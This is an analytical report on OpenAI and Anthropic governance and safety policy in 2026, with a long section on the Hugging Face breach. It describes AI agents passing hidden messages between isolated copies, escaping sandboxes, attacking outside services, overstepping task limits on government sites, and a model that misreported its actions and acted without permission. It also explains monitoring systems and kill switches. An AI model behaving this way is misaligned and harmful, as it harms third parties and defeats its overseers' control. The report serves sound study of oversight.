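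The *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far in saying that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. The memorandum requires the PBC to provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two. If the SSC lacks staff, the nonprofit has probably not asked for them. This is arguably a worse sign than a refusal by the PBC, because it suggests that the directors do not think the committee needs help.

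The agreement changed who sits on the committee. It gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who, like the committee's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano and put him on the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's center for testing AI models. He is a nonvoting observer on the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation.

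Christiano is a risky choice for a company that wants a quiet committee. When he joined, he warned that rapid AI development could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. The *OpenAI Report Card* suspects that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. That may be partly true, but OpenAI could have met the deadline with someone far less critical. The government also loses some of his help, because he has to stay out of all its model evaluations while he advises it.

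### How an outside official could enforce the veto

A company can normally weaken or abolish a board committee when it likes, and the public has no right to sue if the committee is too lenient with management. OpenAI's SSC is unusual because a state official can take the matter to court.

If the PBC released a model over the SSC's objection, or the nonprofit stripped the committee of its powers, that would conflict with the memorandum. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent. The parties agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. The memorandum sets no fines, so California would presumably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply.

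An SSC that let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons would be harder to deal with. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could intervene here too, because the committee's members owe legal duties to the nonprofit's mission. But an attorney general would have to show what the members knew and why they voted as they did, so the paper calls for the SSC to record its reasons at the time of each important decision. And since neither attorney general can veto a release directly, a case might only begin after the model was in use.

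On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack, in the first big test of his willingness to go to court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies with no nonprofit parent and don't require him to prove anything about the SSC's decisions. Nobody has yet tested in court whether an attorney general can enforce the veto.

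The complaint also raises doubts about how much the regular meetings reveal. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. Bonta now alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Its spokesperson replied that the company had dealt with the problem thoroughly and openly, and that the suit singles it out for something every major lab faces, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

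In his office's statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta said he had won concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized". Thirteen months later, he alleged in a lawsuit that the attack resulted from a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but they are more credible because Bonta had strong reason to defend the deal he made.

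OpenAI and the Foundation can reasonably argue that the attorneys general improved the company's governance. The nonprofit kept powers that it would have lost under the first proposal, and an outspoken critic now sits on the SSC. At least for releases, Kolter's testimony is evidence against the *OpenAI Report Card*'s sweeping conclusion that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. The critics' objections to the overlapping boards and the lack of staff are stronger, because the Foundation could fix both problems and has done little about either.

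The same method would not work on most other developers. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes promises to benefit humanity from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Of the three, only OpenAI has a charity as its parent, so an attorney general could not use the same powers to set conditions on how the other two restructure.

### What is still secret

The contract that defines the SSC's approval right is not public. The memorandum required OpenAI to give California a copy, so Bonta's office should know its terms, but outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security" or what happens if the PBC disagrees. OpenAI has also withheld the agreement on staff and resources and the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the SSC's authority.

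The annual report could answer some of these questions. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published one, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum calls for reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI may argue that a report on the year to October 2026 is not yet late. It also does not require the report to mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain when the committee used its powers, what staff and money it has, and whether anyone told it about the incidents that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

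### Whether the veto would survive a stock market listing

Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that OpenAI filed paperwork for a listing in June 2026 and now plans to go public in 2027. On paper, the nonprofit's powers would survive a listing, because they depend on special shares that only its own board can decide to give up, and nothing in the memorandum ends them when the company lists. The SSC's approval right depends on the separate contract, though, and outsiders can't rule out a clause that changes that right after a listing unless they see the contract. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both sets of powers will continue. A listing might make the contract public, since US securities rules generally require companies to file their material contracts.

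New shares would also dilute the nonprofit's 26% stake. If it fell to 15%, removing a PBC director would take about 78% of the other shareholders' votes, rather than 90%.

The nonprofit has a financial reason to want a high share price. In the restructuring it received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the target is roughly $5 trillion before allowing for new shares. Its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the SSC toward speed. The mission-only rule forbids SSC members to consider stockholders' financial interests, including those of the nonprofit. But the nonprofit's directors may find this rule hard to follow, because any money the nonprofit gains would go to charity.

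## OpenAI's pauses and withheld model after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and code. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models, delayed the release of its Astra model, and cancelled the planned release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. No court or regulator had ordered OpenAI to take these steps, and its closest rival at first saw no need to pause.

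### Two months of missed warnings

OpenAI was running many copies of its models as agents, which worked through long tasks without a person directing each step. Each copy was supposed to work alone, with no internet access. OpenAI's researchers later found that the agents had been leaving one another messages since May 12, according to Not For Private Gain. A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand what they meant.

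On June 27, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The repair also wiped the agents' messages, but within days they found another way to communicate.

About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also broke into four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible and told the public on July 21.

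*Not For Private Gain* argues that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. The events of June 27 are the best evidence for this, because by then staff had connected the activity to a particular evaluation and could have stopped it. The messages in May are weaker evidence. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so staff may have stopped treating odd behavior as urgent.

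OpenAI also has tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. When it later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test probably overstates how well the new system would have worked, since OpenAI built it knowing what the agents had done. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if the people who received it had again decided that nothing needed to stop.

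### What OpenAI's safety policy required

OpenAI first published its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

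When OpenAI revised the framework, it explained that the Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendations on two reports, one on what a model can do and one on its safeguards. The company's leadership can reject those recommendations, and the SSC oversees its decisions.

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had placed at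 the Critical level.

The framework required safeguards for a Critical model but did not list any. OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level, but had not done so when Astra reached it. Not For Private Gain argues that the company improvised its safeguards when it needed them.

A safety policy has to set out when work must stop and what the company must achieve before work resumes. OpenAI had written only the first part, so it chose the conditions for restarting while its largest training run was idle, when a company has the most reason to make them lenient. It restarted that run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

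OpenAI could have set minimum requirements, or named someone outside the research teams who had to approve a restart, even though it could fairly say that nobody knew in April 2025 what a model like Astra would require. It had also weakened its ability to prepare. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the company dissolved its Preparedness team right before the breach.

Another part of the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and must disclose the adjustment, according to AINews. It also promises not to meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements just when it has much to lose by falling behind, and OpenAI itself judges compliance with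 most of the conditions.

The events of 2026 did not test the clause. OpenAI did not invoke it in its August and September statements on Astra, although Anthropic had said on August 14 that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

### Two pauses and a withheld model

After the breach, OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. When OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on August 18, smaller runs had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Work on products for customers had continued throughout. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that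 had played a key part in the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Helen Toner, who voted to fire Sam Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. OpenAI released Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra.

On September 20, a model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions again and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI had become much better at detecting problems, and its monitoring system flagged this one within 15 minutes. An employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Under a rule OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause the activity after an alert this serious unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. But OpenAI still could not stop a run promptly. The automatic stop failed, staff were unsure whether the run should end, and someone shut it down by hand only about two and a half hours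 later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until October 1. The pause became public on September 25, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) therefore presented the pause as a decision made that day. OpenAI later dated the pause to September 20 and attributed it to the new escape, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

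On September 28, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of a task and for telling users what it had done. It was less inclined than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. But Jain told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the model was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about its own actions and pushed ahead without asking permission.

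OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of internal testing changing a deployment decision. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will put safety ahead of revenue, because a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still available, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Mowshowitz thought the decision left Anthropic in a strong position, so OpenAI may have lost some customers, but far fewer than it would have lost by withholding GPT-6 Astra itself.

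### Who paid

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference, which means running a model to produce output, is only one part of training. If it made up half of the computing in a run, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. OpenAI is paying for this itself instead of charging customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

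OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a tiny sum compared with OpenAI's cloud contracts. The time lost on its most capable models probably hurt the company more, but outsiders cannot measure that loss.

OpenAI's precautions also inconvenienced customers. The company warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users can review a flagged action and continue, but for developers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. Security specialists who wanted Astra's full abilities for defense had to wait while a small group of testers tried them.

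The disadvantage of falling behind is harder to judge. Axios described the August pause as a split between OpenAI and Anthropic that could put them on different release schedules. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some training by September 2. OpenAI was therefore willing to pause first, but the advantage this gave Anthropic did not last long.

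### The rules OpenAI adopted by November

OpenAI turned several of its emergency measures into standing rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Its most capable models now train with a stored copy of part of the web rather than live internet access.

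OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. To gather part of the evidence, OpenAI directs its strongest models to look for ways out of the training systems. They found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that connected those systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, but the search cannot rule out others that the models missed.

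OpenAI accepted in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it could not yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, so it matters who approves them. The November document provides only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review OpenAI's determinations and that the SSC may oversee them. A safety case therefore need not reach anyone independent of management.

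OpenAI's most direct response to the September failure is Control Room, a central system it announced on November 9. It can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the job's own software doesn't obey. If Control Room itself breaks down, every job loses access to the models. This should prevent a repeat of the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September, provided that someone gives the order, which nobody did on June 27.

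OpenAI has also set deadlines for telling the public about incidents. It will report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones can take longer. It announced the deadlines on September 16, when it also disclosed six more incidents, the earliest nearly a year old, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.

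### Testing the explanations against the dates

Outside pressure grew through the summer and autumn. By August 10, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). News of an investigation by California's attorney general came on September 4. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. California sued OpenAI on November 16. President Trump, however, told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

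| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | New outside pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 and July 7 | Lets an evaluation continue, then resumes evaluations after a crash | None over these incidents |
| After the breach in July | Stops risky research jobs, then pauses some training for two weeks | Hugging Face's disclosure and report to law enforcement |
| August 7 | Pauses Astra work that lacks stricter security | Press coverage of the breach |
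| August 28 | Restarts its largest run | Work on a bill in Congress |
| September 20 | Pauses training of its most capable models | California's investigation |
| September 28 | Withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Reports about government websites |
| November 9–18 | Announces Control Room and staged reviews | FTC demands and California's lawsuit |

OpenAI's own policy best explains its August 7 decision to restrict Astra. The company announced the restrictions the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the policy required them. The policy does not explain why OpenAI stopped risky research jobs in July, before it reached that conclusion. It also does not obviously explain the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, because OpenAI's stated reasons were the model's dishonesty and disregard for permission,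 not a new level of capability.

The breach itself explains the July decision much better. OpenAI has written that it stopped the risky jobs immediately after the breach and used the two-week pause to strengthen the systems that had failed. In August, however, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini.

But OpenAI had not paused after failures in May, June and early July. In September, it stopped its most advanced training for 11 days after a much smaller escape. Either OpenAI learned from the breach how dangerous such failures could be, or the breach meant that another failure would do the company much more harm through lawsuits and lost trust. In the release model, the first explanation raises p and the second raises L. We can't tell the two apart from the order of events, because OpenAI learned what its agents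 had done only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Two decisions suggest that OpenAI was not responding only to publicity. It began the September pause five days before it told the public. It had also suspended its staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after new kinds of failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed the suspension on July 20, a day before the company admitted its part in the breach. However, only a limited group had been using that model, so suspending it caused little disruption.

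Government investigations cannot have caused OpenAI's July and August decisions, because they came after them. Fear of an investigation might have, since Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. The investigations may have encouraged OpenAI to write stricter rules in the autumn, but California's lawsuit came too late to explain most of those rules. OpenAI had already published its guidelines for safety cases in September and announced Control Room a week before the suit.

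There is little public evidence that the SSC caused any of the pauses. On May 12, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about its two formal requests for delay, but the agents began exchanging messages that same day, so he cannot have been describing these events. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation of the breach, but it did not attribute any decision to the committee in its August and September statements on Astra. The SSC works largely in secret and may have done more than is publicly known. Paul Christiano joined it on September 9, in time for the second pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

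The hardest explanation to test is that OpenAI was protecting its reputation before a stock market listing. It was preparing to list throughout this period, so the plan cannot explain why it kept going in early July and stopped in September. A listing also gives a company reasons both to avoid another breach and to keep releasing models. Concern for its reputation may better explain why OpenAI publicized its decisions than why it made them. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that, the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, OpenAI publicly explained why it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

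OpenAI also had reason to worry about losing staff. Its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior safety figures had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The risk of losing employees may have favored caution this time, although the threat of mass departures had defeated the board in 2023.

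### Decisions that release rules do not reach

GPT-6.1 Astra was the only model OpenAI publicly withheld during these months, but its most serious decisions were about training and testing. Staff let an evaluation continue in June, the company resumed its evaluations in July, and it restarted its largest training run in August. A rule that applies only when a company offers a model to the public would not have covered any of these decisions.

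Such a rule might not have required OpenAI to do anything differently before the breach, because the company could have met a strict standard for every product it sold and still have caused the breach. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the attack. The models attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI was testing them without those safeguards.

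OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, has much the same limit. It applies to models that the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases". The Preparedness Framework goes further by covering internal use and requiring safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which omits the promise to stop developing a model that becomes Critical.

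OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine this earlier stage. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors. One of them, the research organization METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the agreements give them only some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, although Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

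## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and safety policy

Anthropic lets outsiders choose most of its directors but leaves release decisions to the board and management, whereas OpenAI gave a committee the power to halt a release. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* had put its expected valuation at $1.5 trillion.

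### Who votes on what

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 to fill a gap it saw in corporate law. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests against profit, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic gave a special share to the LTBT, whose members have no financial stake in the company, so that most directors would eventually answer to someone besides investors.

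The founders' special share came later. The first draft of the prospectus did not include one, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compared seven drafts. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported in August that the company was preparing such shares to help protect the co-founders from outside shareholders' pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, sets out five classes:

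| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
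| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not control it alone. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's vote generally follows the split among Class A voters, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

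The founders' 50.1% share has no expiry date, and new Class A shares do not dilute it. It can lapse if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, but Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking it back.

The founders also own ordinary shares, which Financial Express calculates give each another 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven vote the same way, they therefore have about 61%, and everyone else combined cannot win a general vote against them.

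### Whether the trust controls three seats or four

Anthropic's board has seven seats, so a majority is four. The company writes in its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove that majority. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, though, the trust elects only three directors on its own. It nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the article says the founders will probably control.

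HeadTopics is a weak source because its article is a partly automated rewrite of a CTV News story. But a Reuters report carried by KSL confirms that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is Dario's sister and a fellow founder. Nasdaq normally expects that committee to be independent but exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most board seats. If HeadTopics is right, this exemption gives a founder a say over the trust's fourth director.

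The trust had already lost its majority on the board before the listing. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left the trust with three of the six directors, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie. For more than four months, he and the two directors elected by other shareholders could have let a release go ahead even if all the trust's directors opposed it.

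### Who can change or override the trust

In 2023, Anthropic described three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the board, or with the other stockholders. Large enough supermajorities of stockholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe" because the trust was an experiment, but it did not say what percentages were required. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

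The override was not in the company's certificate of incorporation, at least in the version in force shortly before the listing. That version, loops found, required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes to turn the trust's share into an ordinary one. Any way around the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had still not published in early October.

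Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would probably take part through the Class E shares. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says these shares carry votes on specified protections, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that Anthropic planned to use them as tie-breakers on some issues. On this reading, the founders cannot overrule the trust with their 50.1% of the vote alone, which gives the staff a check on them.

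Outside investors have much less power to change the trust. Suppose a change needed 75% of general votes, with the Class F share counted. Founders voting together would have 61% and would need a little over a third of the other votes, or about three-fifths if the requirement were 85%. These percentages are invented, but with 39% of the vote, outside investors could not reach even a simple majority without some of the founders. The Class F share therefore protects the trust from investors and makes it more dependent on the founders.

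### A dispute over one release

Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, and the founders disagree.

The trustees would probably hear about the danger in time, because Anthropic has routinely sent them its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. They could advise the company to wait but could not order it to, since the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy, as Popular AI notes.

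They could then take their case to the directors they had elected. On a full board, four directors could tell management to hold the model back, and could dismiss Dario Amodei if he refused. But the directors must make up their own minds, and they might sincerely decide that releasing the model served the company's purpose better than delaying it.

The trust could replace its directors if they refused to stop the release. If HeadTopics is right about the seventh seat, however, the trust could replace only three of them without the nominating committee's help. The founders could use their influence on the committee to keep the fourth, and the three new directors could then lose the vote four to three.

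The founders could not use their 50.1% to reinstate directors whom the trust removed, because the Class F share does not vote on those seats, but they control the election of the other three directors. As executives, they could also release the model before the board had acted. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board.

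A release takes much less time than replacing a board, so the founders would have the advantage in a sudden dispute. They could also ask employees to help override the trust, or to threaten to leave with them, as Altman's supporters did. The trustees might also face a lawsuit. The company and some large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, as quoted in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

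The trust's best chance of stopping a release is to choose the right directors long beforehand. In the hypothetical example above, a director who gives the expected harm to outsiders more than two-fifths of its full weight would delay the release. If four such directors were already on the board, the trustees would not have to remove anyone to stop the release.

### What the trustees have done

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and Anthropic said in January 2026 that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The company therefore has some influence over who is supposed to check it. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

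Two of the first five trustees left within a year. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with his work at RAND, a policy research organization. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt releases, which gives him much more direct power over models than he had as a trustee.

The trust's best-documented actions are appointments. In April 2026 it put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on the board. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official whom the trust also appears to have chosen, make up the board's safety and risk committee. This gives the trust an indirect way to influence release decisions, through two people who should see more than an ordinary director would.

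The trust also has a right to advance notice of some major steps, including, according to loops, a transfer of most of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable model. It is not known to have removed a director or stopped a release. The trust does not seem to have felt much urgency about keeping its majority, since it left Kreps's seat empty for months while the company launched a powerful model and prepared its stock market listing.

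### Insulation from investors, and from everyone else

The design stops investors from punishing a cautious decision, which is what Anthropic most clearly wanted. In an ordinary listed company, shareholders who dislike a long delay can vote out directors or support a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave HeadTopics' source the example of Twitter, whose directors had to choose between resisting Elon Musk and fulfilling a duty to accept his high offer. A public benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than the price. Anthropic's investors would also need some of the founders' votes to force such a sale.

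The arrangement is also more stable than OpenAI's was in 2023. A single investor would find it hard to force out the trust's directors, and investors knew about the trust when they bought their shares. Anthropic phased in the trust's power over several years, which gave the company time to correct mistakes. But employees were the decisive group at OpenAI, and Anthropic's share structure can't prevent its own employees from leaving.

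The founders are protected from outside investors but still have a financial interest of their own. After the listing, each holds about 3.2% of the Class A stock, or more than a fifth between them, so a release that raises the share price makes them richer, although they have pledged to give away most of their wealth. The structure also relies heavily on their judgment. Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which may be true, but they are also executives whose decisions the trust is meant to check.

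In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The criticism is weaker now because the trust has elected directors and the prospectus describes the trust's powers in more detail. It still applies to decisions about releasing models, because nobody outside the company has seen the trustees get their way in a disagreement with the founders.

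Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair given its recent choices for the board, who have more experience running large organizations than judging AI models. A director who has run a drug company knows a lot about holding back a product that has not passed its trials, but the board still needs some standard for deciding when a model has failed.

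### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and protection against misuse. The company promised to pause training if its models were becoming dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, and to wait until the safeguards caught up.

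The promise was demanding because it made no exception for what rivals were doing. In terms of the release model, Anthropic had promised to ignore B, its gain from not waiting, whenever an AI model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards.

Anthropic could still change the thresholds and safeguards. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for the third level about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that level. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that handled the model. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic relaxed it just before it would have applied, so the company has not shown that the requirement could delay a release.

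The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause on its own. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and provides for regular risk reports. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it has a significant lead over its rivals and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. It also found that a single company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. These are serious reasons. A lone pause may reduce the danger very little if the danger comes from whichever model is most advanced and less careful rivals keep developing theirs.

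But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. A promise to pause even if rivals don't is useful mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation came closer. The commitment it kept applies when the company is well ahead, when losing ground would do it little harm. The clause on rivals' releases in OpenAI's safety policy has a similar weakness.

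*The Filing*, an unsigned post on thesythesis.ai, is more critical, arguing that the Pentagon "captured the mission before Wall Street had a chance". Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude at the time. The post offers little evidence, and Anthropic's own reasons are enough to explain the change without pressure from the military. But the post is right about the order of events. Anthropic dropped the promise months before it had any public shareholders, so the listing cannot have caused the change directly, although plans for one might have contributed.

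The trust did not prevent the change either. Anthropic's procedure was to consult the trustees before the board approved changes to the policy. If it followed that procedure in February, the trustees either accepted that the promise would be dropped or failed to persuade the board to keep it.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It said the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

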